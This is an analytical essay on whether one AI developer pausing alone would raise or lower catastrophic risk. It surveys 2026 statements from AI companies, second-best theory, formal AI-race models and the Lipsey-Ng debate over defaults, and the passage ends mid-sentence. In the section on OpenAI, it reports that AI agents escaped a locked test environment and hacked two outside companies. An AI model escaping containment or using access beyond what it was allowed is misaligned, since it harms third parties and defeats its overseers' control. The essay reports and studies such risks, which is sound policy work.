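# Who must prove that a lone pause in AI development helps or backfires

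## Why theory cannot say whether a lone pause helps or backfires

A lone pause is a decision by one AI developer to slow or stop training or releasing its models while its rivals remain free to continue. By late 2026, people who agreed that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm were arguing about whether such a pause would make the world safer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in its scaling policy of February 2026 that a developer pausing alone could leave the world less safe. Some campaigners for a pause expect it to make the world safer. They argue that rivals copy the leader's research, so if the leader stops, the rivals have to make discoveries themselves and everyone slows down.

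A *backfire claim* is the claim that a given lone pause would raise total risk, and a *help claim* is the claim that it would lower total risk. Both depend on how rivals respond. The *replacement effect* occurs when rivals take the place of the developer that paused. The *imitation effect* occurs when rivals slow down because they have less to copy, or become more careful because they follow the developer's example. The two effects can occur at the same time.

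In the autumn of 2026 the argument centred on a slogan, "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", or SURA. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, explains it in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) as advice that employees who believe their company is recklessly building a world-ending technology should leave at once and explain their concerns to the media and governments. Others apply the slogan to whole companies, which they say should stop even if no one else does. The essayist Scott Alexander wrote against it. In a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), he puts a mutual pause that includes governments first, and a pause among the companies most concerned with alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend) second. Buterin objects to Alexander's fallback, "plan C", which he thinks amounts to racing, described in gentler terms. Under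 that plan, the more careful companies build dangerous systems ahead of everyone else, spend their lead on safety work and release at the last possible moment.

The economics blogger Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, argues that a pause by the leading companies would backfire. Companies can lower risk through costly measures, such as monitoring training more closely or delaying when a situation looks dangerous, but only if they have a lead over the trailing firms and some market power. If the leaders paused, the trailing firms would catch up, and companies would choose riskier strategies. The AI safety researcher Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replies that objections of this sort address a weak version of the idea. Irving defends a pause in which a company halts its capability research, moves the staff to alignment and product work, and resumes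 training if nobody follows.

### What companies have promised alone and what they ask of everyone

Four public statements from 2026 deal with the pace of AI. Three come from Anthropic or its chief executive, and they mix steps the company will take whatever its rivals do with steps it wants every developer to take. Only the steps it will take regardless can amount to a lone pause. The fourth is a letter in which employees of several laboratories make a request but no promises.

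Anthropic's June post *When AI builds itself* discusses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. Anthropic promised to do research and to help build the systems that a credible slowdown would need, chiefly ways for developers to check that others have really stopped. If such systems existed, it said, it would expect to slow down or pause if the other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. This leaves the company free to continue as long as either condition is unmet. Anthropic asked much more of everyone else. Several well-funded laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, with agreed rules on what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who settles disputes. Anthropic thought this would be hard to police, since a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo and whoever cheats could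 take the lead.

The June post also makes two judgements about pausing alone. The stronger one is that a slowdown could backfire, leaving everyone less safe, if it simply lets the least cautious developers catch up. The milder one is that a single laboratory could pause at once, but that this "accomplishes much less" because it would change the front-runner without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. A reader could accept the milder judgement and still think that a lone pause does some good.

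The day before, OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, had instead argued that no single laboratory, company or special interest should decide the pace of innovation and that democratic governments must set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*. Within weeks, it had still stopped some of its own work. On July 21, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). So a lone pause has happened, though it was a response to an accident, not a strategy of restraint.

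The staff letter, "Pacing the Frontier", came a week later. Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 signatories from the leading laboratories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reprints the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* with an early tally by employer: 546 names from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google and its DeepMind laboratory, about 4% of their combined staff. The letter does not bind any company. The signatories ask only that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Mowshowitz stresses that this is a request to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one. The signatories also say that every company and every country is under intense competitive pressure not to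 slow down alone.

In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower improvement in the capabilities of AI models and set out three steps. Anthropic committed to taking only the first step on its own, which is to give outside evaluators the kind of ongoing access that employees have. The second step needs coordination among companies in democratic countries, and the third needs coordination among governments worldwide. Embedded evaluators can check whether a company keeps a promise about pace, but their presence does not itself slow development.

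Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), went further, proposing legislation on five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. This time Anthropic also slowed down on its own. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research to improve the capabilities of later ones. It also postponed pre-training its next model from November to January, and will delay it further if its safety and security work falls short. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. These details appear in BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), which also reports that Amodei recommends a waiting period of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry. Lotz (2026),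 in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, adds that no security incident prompted the delay and that Amodei considers six weeks a very substantial sacrifice when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

By the definition above, these are small lone pauses, proposed by a chief executive who in the same essay calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". Roughly, 14 days is what Anthropic will do alone, and 60 to 90 days is what it thinks right for everyone. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer laughably small. If six more generations of models separate the start of full self-improvement from the point where nobody can stop it, six waits of 14 days add up to only 84 days. Häggström thinks the company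 should stop unconditionally, on the moral principle that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay its destruction. But the 84 days include only Anthropic's own delay. The world gains fewer days or none if a rival gets to the dangerous point first, and may gain more if rivals adopt the same wait.

Amodei's case for acting alone rests on the imitation effect. He argues that a company which shows responsible practice to be possible leads others to follow, partly through hiring, and he calls this "Race to the Top". Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the firms they turned down which safety practice decided their choice, and Amodei reports that those firms soon take more interest in it. This evidence is one executive's recollection, and it concerns practices that a competitor can copy with little effort, whereas copying a six-week delay would set the competitor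 back six weeks. Amodei also concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Pause advocates start from a similar premise when they argue that the field would slow if a leader stopped.

### The second-best theorem

Economists encountered the general form of this problem in 1956. *The General Theory of Second Best*, by Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster, showed that if something prevents one of the conditions for an ideal economy from holding, meeting the others is in general no longer the best course, even where it remains possible. Until then, it had been common to assume that a government should bring about any of these conditions it could, whatever the state of the rest.

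A monopolist, for example, holds down output to keep its price up, which breaks one condition of an ideal market. If its factory also pollutes a river, and no law against that is expected, the low output also limits the pollution. Breaking up the monopoly would restore competition and raise output, but it could leave the town better or worse off, depending on how bad the pollution is and how much people want the product.

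The proof begins with an ordinary problem of choosing the best quantities. Let F(x₁, …, xₙ) measure whatever is worth having as much of as possible, and let G(x₁, …, xₙ) = 0 describe what is feasible. Write Fᵢ for the amount by which F rises when xᵢ rises slightly, and Gᵢ likewise. At the best point, which economists call the *first best*,

Fᵢ / Fₙ = Gᵢ / Gₙ  for every i from 1 to n − 1.

In words, the rate at which it is worth exchanging one quantity for another equals the rate at which the constraint permits the exchange. Each value of i gives one ideal condition. Now suppose that the condition for x₁ cannot hold, and that the best anyone can get is

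F₁ / Fₙ = k · G₁ / Gₙ, with k different from 1.

Maximising F subject to both constraints, with a multiplier λ on the original one and μ on the new one, gives for each of the remaining quantities

Fᵢ / Fₙ = [Gᵢ + (μ/λ)(Qᵢ − kRᵢ)] / [Gₙ + (μ/λ)(Qₙ − kRₙ)].

Here Qᵢ is the change in the ratio F₁/Fₙ when xᵢ rises slightly, and Rᵢ is the same for G₁/Gₙ. Written out,

Qᵢ = (Fₙ F₁ᵢ − F₁ Fₙᵢ) / Fₙ².

The terms with two subscripts are the *cross-effects*. F₁ᵢ is how much the value of a little more x₁ changes as xᵢ changes. The old rule, Fᵢ/Fₙ = Gᵢ/Gₙ, holds only if μ is zero or the extra terms cancel. Otherwise, the best value of Fᵢ/Fₙ is above or below the old one, depending on the cross-effects, and the general theory doesn't give their signs or sizes. Even knowing every sign would not be enough to determine the direction, because Qᵢ is the difference between two products, and either could be larger.

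F in this algebra need not stand for economic welfare. The philosopher David Wiens argues this in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, which separates the mathematical model from its usual economic interpretation and shows how to give it others. He adds that the theorem's implications within any one domain are more specific than people usually suppose.

### The theorem applied to one developer among several

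For AI, the first best is for all developers to move at a safe pace, which makes one condition per developer. A lone pause meets one condition while the others remain unmet, so under the theorem of the second best we can't presume that it improves the outcome.

A version with two parties shows where the uncertainty enters. Let *a* be the pace of developer A, and let *b* stand for how fast and how carelessly its rivals work. Total risk is R(a, b), which rises with both. The rivals' conduct depends on what A does, so b = r(a). When A changes its pace slightly, total risk changes at the rate

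dR/da = Rₐ + R_b · r′(a).

The first term, Rₐ, is the direct effect, since slower work by A means less risk from A. The second is the cross-effect, which depends on how rivals react. If they fill the gap when A slows, r′(a) is negative and works against the pause. If they slow down or take more care, r′(a) is positive and the pause does more good than A's restraint alone would. A small slowdown backfires exactly when r′(a) is less than −Rₐ/R_b, that is, when the rivals' reaction adds more risk than A's slowdown directly removes.

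Suppose, using invented figures, that over the next three years A's work has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, rival B's has 3% and rival C's has 5%. For simplicity, the total risk is the sum of these, 10%. A is considering a one-year pause that would cut its own share from 2 points to 1.

| Invented figures, in percentage points | If replacement is strong | If imitation is strong |
|---|---|---|
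| Total risk without a pause | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| A's own risk falls | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Replacement effect | +1.5 | +0.4 |
| Imitation effect | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| Total risk with the pause | 10.2 | 8.8 |

The same pause by the same company raises total risk in one column and lowers it in the other because B and C behave differently. Reasoning about the ideal cannot establish how they will behave. In this example, the pause backfires if the replacement effect exceeds the imitation effect by more than one point.

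The direct effect can also be disputed. Amodei holds that carefully built systems are among the best defenses against careless or malicious ones, and that Anthropic's existence can lower the risk from the industry as a whole. If he is right, A's pause would remove some protection along with some danger, and the one-point gain in the table would shrink or even become a loss. Critics who think A's models are the most likely source of disaster would estimate a larger gain.

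People on both sides can overstate the theorem. It shows that partial moves towards an ideal can fail, but not how often they do. In some cases the old rules largely survive. If the cross-effects are zero, the familiar conditions still hold among the quantities that the broken condition does not affect. The equivalent here is a world in which rivals would behave in exactly the same way whether or not A paused, so the pause would simply take a point off the total. A company that cites its rivals' recklessness as a reason to carry on therefore still needs to explain how the rivals would respond to a pause and how much that would matter. Campaigners who argue that A should slow down because everyone should need to explain the same thing.

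The theorem does not rule out knowing whether a lone pause helps or backfires. The cross-effects are facts about particular firms: how much they copy from the leader, how quickly they could absorb its customers and researchers, and how they have reacted to restraint before. Evidence can bear on all of these even when it does not settle them. Lipsey himself later disagreed with the economist Yew-Kwang Ng about how to act when the evidence leaves even the direction of an effect in doubt.

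### Terms for deciding under doubt

It matters who has to prove what, because the answer depends on evidence that may not settle the question before a decision is due. Lawyers have terms for this. The *burden of persuasion* is the duty to convince the decision-maker or lose. The *burden of production* is the lighter duty to present enough evidence for the decision-maker to consider a question. The *standard of proof* is how probable a claim must be before the decision-maker acts on it. The *default* is what the decision-maker does if neither side proves its case.

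Much of the dispute over SURA is about who bears the burden of persuasion, as well as about rivals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, treats stopping as the obvious course for anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone, and demands a very good reason from those who continue. This makes pausing the default and requires those who say it would backfire to make their case. Suppose A's board accepts the invented figures but, after hearing both sides, still cannot tell whether it faces the 10.2 or the 8.8. Under Mowshowitz's rule it would pause, but on the same evidence it would continue if its default were to carry on until someone proved that a pause would help.

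## Stating the claim so that evidence can bear on it

Before A's board can look for evidence that a pause would backfire, it has to know which pause is meant, because some pauses could help while others backfire. Anthropic's scaling policy is not specific enough about this. It says that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others went on training and deploying systems without strong protections, the world could become less safe. The least protected systems would then determine how fast everyone moves, and more careful companies could no longer do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen. It is hard to think of an observation that would count against the argument. If a company paused for a month and no disaster followed, a supporter could reply that Anthropic had longer pauses or worse rivals in mind. The claim that a pause "could" make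 the world less safe would also be true even if the chance were only one in a thousand.

### What the claim has to specify

A testable claim fixes five things: who pauses, what stops, for how long, compared with what, and which harm counts.

The claim should name who pauses, because developers differ in how careful they are and in how much others copy from them. If the leader stops, rivals lose the work they were copying, but they lose almost nothing if the fifth-place company stops. The claim should also name the rivals. Axios reports a fear among American laboratories and policymakers that a unilateral slowdown would cede the frontier to China, where open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are closing the gap. If an American competitor with similar safeguards took the lead instead, the danger would change much less.

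A developer can stop training, internal use or release. If it stops training but keeps selling its current models, it keeps its income, and rivals can still study those models. Stopping releases while training continues gives rivals less to copy, but the dangerous system still exists inside the company. The OpenAI agents that hacked into other companies in July had escaped from a test environment, so a halt to releases alone would not have stopped them. Anthropic's 14-day wait restricts only one internal use, research on later models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, the company's original policy went much further, committing it to pause both development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

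The length of the pause matters because rivals need time to catch up. If the leading companies are a few months apart, a two-week pause will usually leave their order unchanged and a two-year pause will not. The claim should also give the starting date and the condition for resuming, because pausing until the developer has solved alignment is very different from pausing until March.

People often claim that a lone pause helps or backfires without saying what they are comparing it with. When Anthropic said in June that a lone pause "accomplishes much less", it was comparing it with a pause by everyone, but a single company has to choose between pausing alone and not pausing. One could also compare a lone pause with continuing development with a larger safety budget, or with pausing later, when the systems are more dangerous but also more useful for safety research.

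Finally, the harm has to be a harm to the world over a stated period, such as the chance that anyone's AI causes a global catastrophe in the next ten years. A pause can harm the company that pauses, for example by losing it customers, and still lower total risk. Many formal models of AI races concern only what is good for the racers. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), for example, analyzes when pausing is in a state's own interest, using a model in which two states each choose to race or pause.

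### How a pause changes total risk

A lone pause affects total risk through at least six channels.

| Channel | Effect on total risk |
|---|---|
| The developer's own risk | Falls, at least while the pause lasts |
| Replacement effect | Raises risk if the rivals are less careful, lowers it if they are more careful |
| Imitation effect | Lowers risk |
| Time for safety work | Lowers risk if researchers use the time and developers use the results |
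| Loss of influence and safety research | Raises risk |
| Effects on later agreements | Could go either way |

The risk from the developer's own work may rise again once the pause ends. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), human players who were behind chose unsafe development more often. A company that has lost its lead might also cut corners to win it back, so a claim that covers only the months of the pause would miss part of the effect.

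*Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes the argument about time for safety work, using a simple model by Joe Carlsmith. In the model, safety research widens the range of capabilities that developers can handle safely, while other research makes the most advanced systems more capable. Someone has to hold capabilities back whenever they are about to exceed the safe range. Racing makes that harder and leaves less AI labour for safety research. But when one developer pauses alone, its extra safety work mostly protects its own systems, and makes rivals' systems safer only if the rivals adopt the results.

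Anthropic worries that a developer that pauses alone would lose the ability to do safety research, which is a reason to expect the pause to backfire. How much of that ability it loses depends on what it stops and for how long. If it stops only the training of new models, its researchers can still study the ones it has. After three months those models would probably still resemble the most advanced ones elsewhere, but after three years they might not. A pause could therefore help safety research if it is short and harm it if it is long.

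The effect on later agreements is the hardest to classify as helpful or harmful. A pause might show governments that stopping is practical, or the developer might give away a concession it could have traded for a rival's promise to stop too.

### An example in which a small change reverses the answer

The earlier table took the size of each effect as given. A different invented example shows where the effects come from. Suppose that one AI system turns out to be decisive, meaning that whoever builds it settles how things go for everyone. Let q be the chance that the careful developer builds it, a the risk of catastrophe if it does, and b the risk if a rival does. Total risk is

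R = q·a + (1 − q)·b.

With q = 0.6, a = 0.10 and b = 0.20, total risk is 0.06 + 0.08 = 0.140. If the careful developer pauses, it becomes less likely to build the decisive system but has more time to make its own system safe.

| Invented figures | No pause | Pause, rivals unchanged | Pause, rivals more careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| q, chance that the careful developer's system is decisive | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
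| a, risk if it is | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| b, risk if a rival's is | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| R, total risk | 0.140 | 0.144 | 0.132 |

The pause backfires in the middle column and helps in the last one. Writing q′, a′ and b′ for the values after the pause, the change in risk splits into three parts:

R′ − R = q′(a′ − a) + (q − q′)(b − a) + (1 − q′)(b′ − b).

The first part is the gain from the developer's own extra care, 0.4 × (−0.04) = −0.016. The second is the replacement effect, 0.2 × 0.10 = +0.020. Together, these two parts raise risk by 0.004. The third is the imitation effect, which is zero if rivals do not change and 0.6 × (−0.02) = −0.012 if they become more careful.

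The pause breaks even when 0.4 × 0.06 + 0.6b = 0.140, so b is about 0.193. If rivals were only about 3% safer than assumed, the answer would change from backfire to help. With b fixed at 0.20, the pause also breaks even if q is about 0.43 instead of 0.40, or if a is 0.05 instead of 0.06. Nobody can estimate such quantities that precisely. If the true figures were anything like these, a confident claim in either direction would be unjustified.

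The replacement term contains b − a, the difference in danger between the rivals and the developer that pauses. If they are equally dangerous, the term is zero. Anyone who says a pause would backfire because rivals would take over is therefore also claiming that those rivals are more dangerous, and needs evidence for that too.

The example treats all rivals as one and leaves out both the timing of the catastrophe and any later agreements. Above all, it assumes that only one system matters. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an online essay on the payoffs from racing, makes the same assumption, on the grounds that the first superintelligent system could defeat or prevent any later one. Its author notes in a comment that if the losing side's misaligned system can still cause disaster, both sides can prefer to pause regardless of what the other does.

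Suppose that both systems get built and that each can cause a catastrophe independently of the other. Total risk is then 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), which is 0.280 without the pause under the invented figures. The pause lowers it to 0.248 even if rivals do not change their behavior. It would backfire only if b rose above about 0.234. So people who agree about how rivals would respond can still disagree about the pause, because some expect the first powerful system to protect the world from later ones and others do not.

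### A race to be first

The example takes q, a and b as given, but in a formal race model they follow from what the developers want and know. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes n teams competing to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's system succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. When µ is large, capability affects who wins more than cutting corners does.

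A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Take the case in which nobody knows any team's capability, not even their own. Suppose that every team has chosen safety s, and one team lowers it by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth s·e more than letting a rival win, so it gains εse/µ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it now has a more dangerous system, which costs it ε/n. In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so

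s = µ/(en), and the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en),

as long as µ is less than en. Otherwise every team takes full precautions.

If each team knows only its own capability, a team with capability c chooses s = c/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take more risks. If all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, and its safety depends on Δ, its lead over the second team. It chooses s = Δ/e, again up to 1, which is just enough to make it not worth the second team's while to cut corners and overtake. For µ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

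| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 20.0% | 0% | 60.0% |
| Only their own | 18.8% | 44.4% | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Everyone's | 22.9% | 45.2% | 41.7% | 67.2% |

More teams, more enmity and more knowledge all raise the risk in this case, but not in every case. When teams know only their own capability and µ is high, adding teams lowers the risk, because only weak teams skimp on safety and a weak team seldom beats many rivals. When µ and enmity are both low, it can be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own.

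If a lone pause means that a team drops out for good, the model mostly supports the claim that pausing helps. With e = 1, µ = 2 and no team knowing any team's capability, going from five teams to four cuts the risk from 60% to 50%. But the teams in the model are all alike before the race starts, which rules out the main reason to expect a backfire, namely that the team dropping out is more careful than the rest.

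If a team that pauses alone loses ground, the effect on risk depends on which team pauses. Suppose that capabilities are public, e = 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.6, so it chooses safety of 0.6 and the risk is 40%. If the leader slows down until its lead is 0.2, the risk rises to 80%. If the second team stops instead and the next one is 0.9 behind the leader, the risk falls to 10%. This resembles Decker's argument that companies can take precautions only when they have a lead. In this model, though, the leader cuts safety to stay in front. A company that had paused out of caution might let itself be overtaken instead.

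### Recent models of a lone slowdown

Newer models of AI competition let rivals react over time. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three equally dangerous laboratories that each choose how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. A laboratory that arrives early has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys what all three have. When they race, each devotes 50% and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If one cuts its share to 0.06%, the level that would be best for all three jointly, the other two cut theirs to 35% and the risk falls to 57%. Gan's formula gives a risk of about 61% if the other two stay at 50%, so most of the reduction comes directly from the laboratory that slows.

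However, rivals will not necessarily slow down. For small changes, Gan shows that they slow down only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times what each laboratory keeps regardless of who wins, where N is the number of laboratories. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. The threshold is 3 for three laboratories and 8 for four, so if the prize were five times what each laboratory keeps, rivals would slow down with three laboratories but speed up with four.

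A companion paper is about two countries instead of companies. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, has a leading country that restrains its whole industry and a follower whose safety knowledge grows half as fast. The follower makes progress through its own research, at a rate a, and by copying, which closes a fraction δ of the gap each month. If the leader stops when the gap is G and these rates stay constant, the follower needs

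T = (1/δ) · ln(1 + δG/a)

months to catch up. Copying slows as the gap closes, so this is longer than the original lead. In the full model, a follower six months behind takes 12 months to catch up, because copying provides 81% of its progress at the start. Both durations are assumptions that Gan takes from a scenario, and the 81% follows from them.

The results depend heavily on what the leader stops and what it does with the computing power this frees. They also depend on whether the danger ends when the first country reaches the final level of capability or continues until both countries have reached it.

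| What the leading country does | Chance of catastrophe if the first arrival ends the danger | Chance if the danger lasts until both arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does more safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Pauses for 12 months and gives all its computing power to customers | 71% | 96% |
| Slows whenever needed to keep monthly risk below a ceiling | 97% | 99% |
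| Uses models that are some months old for its research | 87% | 97% |

In the middle column, both pauses help, but the ceiling and the use of old models backfire. These two measures slow the leader late, when systems are already very capable, so the less careful follower can catch up at the most dangerous time. Anthropic's 14-day wait works similarly to the use of old models, although Gan's delay is measured in months. In the last column, using old models lowers the risk slightly. Under that assumption, it would also help a great deal if rivals adopted what the pausing side learned. Gan finds that if the follower adopted half of the leader's safety progress, the chance of catastrophe with a 12-month safety pause would be 47% instead of 94%.

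These percentages are illustrations, not forecasts. They show that one slowdown can lower risk and another can raise it, even when the same party slows down and faces the same rival.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) rule out backfire by assumption. In their model, two firms advance while the level of capability that is safe rises at a steady rate. The risk depends only on how far the more capable firm is above that level, whichever firm it is. If the leader pauses, safety research catches up, and the follower adds no danger until it passes the leader. Since neither firm can exceed a maximum speed, a pause can never make things worse than if both had raced at that speed throughout. This result holds only if the firm that takes the lead is no more dangerous than the one that paused.

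Fudenberg and Koh's model is also relevant to later agreements, because they show that the threat of future racing can give firms a reason to go slowly now. A developer that promised never to resume would give up that threat, but one that paused on the condition that others follow, as Irving proposes, would keep it. Fudenberg and Koh also find that slow progress is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, since a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival responds.

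Even the direct effects of replacement can be ambiguous. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms raises the risk, but giving each firm more resources can raise or lower it, depending on whether the number of firms is above or below a critical value. A pause could both leave fewer firms in the race and give each of them more resources, if they hired the pausing company's staff and bought its chips.

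### A checklist for a well-stated claim

A backfire claim or help claim is ready to be tested when it answers these questions:

- Which developer pauses, how far ahead or behind is it, and which rivals matter?
- Does it stop training, internal use, release or some combination, and what do its staff and computing power do instead?
- When does the pause start, how long does it last, and what would end it early?
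- What would the developer do otherwise?
- Which harm counts, to whom, and over how many years?
- Which channels raise the risk, which lower it, and roughly how large is each?
- Does the first very powerful system end the danger from later ones?
- Are the rivals more dangerous than the developer that pauses, and by how much?
- How likely is the predicted effect, and what could an observer see within a stated time that would count against it?

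## Choosing a default when the direction is unknown

Even if a claim covers every question on that checklist, A's board may be unable to tell whether a pause would raise or lower total risk. The board then needs a default, and Lipsey and Ng disagree about how to choose one.

An example from trade shows how a policymaker may not know even which way to change a policy. Lipsey (2007), in *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee*, describes a small country that makes one good, X, and imports two others, Y and Z. The tariff on Z is fixed, and an official must set the tariff on Y. If people tend to use Y together with X, the best tariff on Y is higher than the one on Z. If Y can replace both of the other goods, the best tariff is between zero and the tariff on Z. If people use Y together with Z, the country should subsidise Y. An official who knows nothing about how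 people use these goods cannot tell whether to raise or lower the tariff on Y. Ng calls this condition *informational poverty*.

### Ng's case for the first-best rule

When the direction is unknown, Ng recommends following the first-best rule, the rule that would be right if everything else were in order. For a polluting factory, that rule is a tax equal to the harm its smoke does. In the 1977 paper *Towards a Theory of Third-Best*, Ng accepts the theorem of the second best but argues that second-best rules are too complicated to use once the cost of information counts. Under *informational scarcity*, where the decision-maker has imperfect evidence about the direction and size of a useful departure from the first-best rule, Ng would adjust the rule to fit the evidence. Under *informational poverty*, where the decision-maker lacks that evidence, Ng argues that the first-best rule gives the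 best result on average.

The argument depends on Ng's assumption that welfare is a concave function of the policy, so that each further step away from the best setting does more damage than the last. Suppose that harm equals the square of the distance from the best setting, and that problems elsewhere in the economy have moved the best setting three units away from the first-best rule, with equal odds of left and right. Following the rule then causes a harm of 9. Moving one unit in a random direction reduces the harm to 4 or raises it to 16, for an average of 10, so it is better to follow the rule.

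Lipsey lists several other economists who have relied on this result. He also lists a 2008 report in which Australia's Productivity Commission thought that following first-best rules and ignoring other distortions would be approximately right.

### Lipsey's case for staying put

Lipsey, in *Generality Versus Context Specificity* (2017), replies that the same reasoning works from any starting point. Suppose the tax on some good is 7%, for no particular reason, and the official in charge does not know whether the best tax is higher or lower. If the curve is concave, a small change in the wrong direction loses more than one in the right direction gains. The official should therefore leave the tax at 7%, even if the first-best rule calls for no tax. Lipsey had missed this point in 2007, when he criticized only Ng's assumption about the curve.

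Ng answered in *Theory of third best* (2017), and Lipsey quotes and disputes the answer in *Economic Policy With and Without Maximizing Rules*. Ng objects that economics would be useless for public policy if it advised keeping whatever situation exists. Lipsey responds that he would give that advice only under informational poverty, and that officials usually know more than that. Ng also says that an arbitrary starting point gives no reason to expect a concave curve, so the argument cannot justify staying there. Lipsey takes this as an admission that Ng's proof covers only an economy that was in perfect order until something disturbed it, which is a situation no official has ever faced.

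They also disagree about the smoking factory. Ng would impose the full first-best tax without knowing how the tax interacts with the rest of the economy, and suggests that Lipsey would do nothing. Lipsey says he would tax the factory too, because everyone knows that less smoke is better, which makes this a case of scarcity. He would do nothing only if he could not tell whether the smoke did net harm or net good.

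In their joint *Concluding Comments to the Debate*, Lipsey and Ng agree that both theories are formally correct but still disagree about when Ng's main result applies. Lipsey thinks it applies only where people already follow the first-best rule, while Ng thinks it applies whether they do or not.

### Why the default depends on where ignorance is centred

A little algebra shows how both theories can be correct. Let t be the policy and s the best setting, which nobody knows, and let the value of the outcome be

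W = −(t − s)².

Write m for the expected value of s, E[s]. Since t − s = (t − m) − (s − m), the expected loss is

E[(t − s)²] = (t − m)² − 2(t − m)·E[s − m] + E[(s − m)²].

The middle term is zero because s is on average equal to m, which leaves

E[(t − s)²] = (t − E[s])² + Var(s).

The variance of s does not depend on t, so no choice of policy can reduce it. The best choice is t = E[s].

The first-best rule is at 0, the current setting is at c, and the best setting, s, is unknown. Ng treats s as equally likely to be any given distance above or below the first-best rule, so E[s] = 0 and the best policy is 0. Lipsey makes the same assumption around the current setting, so E[s] = c and the best policy is c. Moving from c to 0 gains c² on average under Ng's assumption and loses c² on average under Lipsey's. Ng is therefore right that the rule can justify a move as well as staying put, provided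 that ignorance is centred on the rule. But concavity does not determine the centre, and the two economists reach different defaults because they put it in different places.

Someone choosing between the current setting and the first-best rule should pick whichever is closer to E[s]. In Lipsey's numerical example, which fits this rule well, consumers value three goods equally. One is untaxed and another carries a fixed 10% tax. The best tax on the third is then 4.8%, because a small tax sends some buyers back to the good that the 10% tax drove them away from. Abolishing the third good's tax lowers welfare unless that tax is above about 9.8%. The quadratic formula puts the threshold at twice the best tax, or 9.6%.

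The formula is less accurate when the fixed tax is large. *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory* (Lipsey, 2012) reports results for a different model of consumers' tastes. With a fixed tax of 100%, the best tax on the other good is 26%, and abolishing the tax on that good does harm unless the tax is above 61%. Doubling the best tax would put that threshold at 52%.

Lipsey concludes in the 2012 paper that following Ng's advice can be seriously harmful, but his examples show the direction of the harm better than its size. In the case with the 10% tax, Lipsey's equations imply that abolishing the other tax reduces consumers' welfare by at most about 0.02% of income. Even if the fixed tax were 100%, the loss in that model would be at most about 1%.

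Equal odds that a change will help or backfire are not enough to establish either default, because the sizes of the possible gain and loss also matter. If the best setting is equally likely to be two units below the current one or six units above it, the average is two units above, and moving there is better than staying. In the invented figures for A's one-year pause, total risk with the pause is equally likely to be 10.2% or 8.8%. That averages 9.5%, against 10.0% without the pause, so A's board should pause even though it does not know whether pausing would raise or lower the risk. The board would need a default only if it had no idea how large the possible gain and loss were, or if they balanced.

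The default still matters when there is some evidence, because weak evidence should move a decision-maker only part of the way from it. Suppose that beliefs about s follow a bell curve centred on d with variance v, and that a study then estimates s as x, with an error of variance u. The new expected value is

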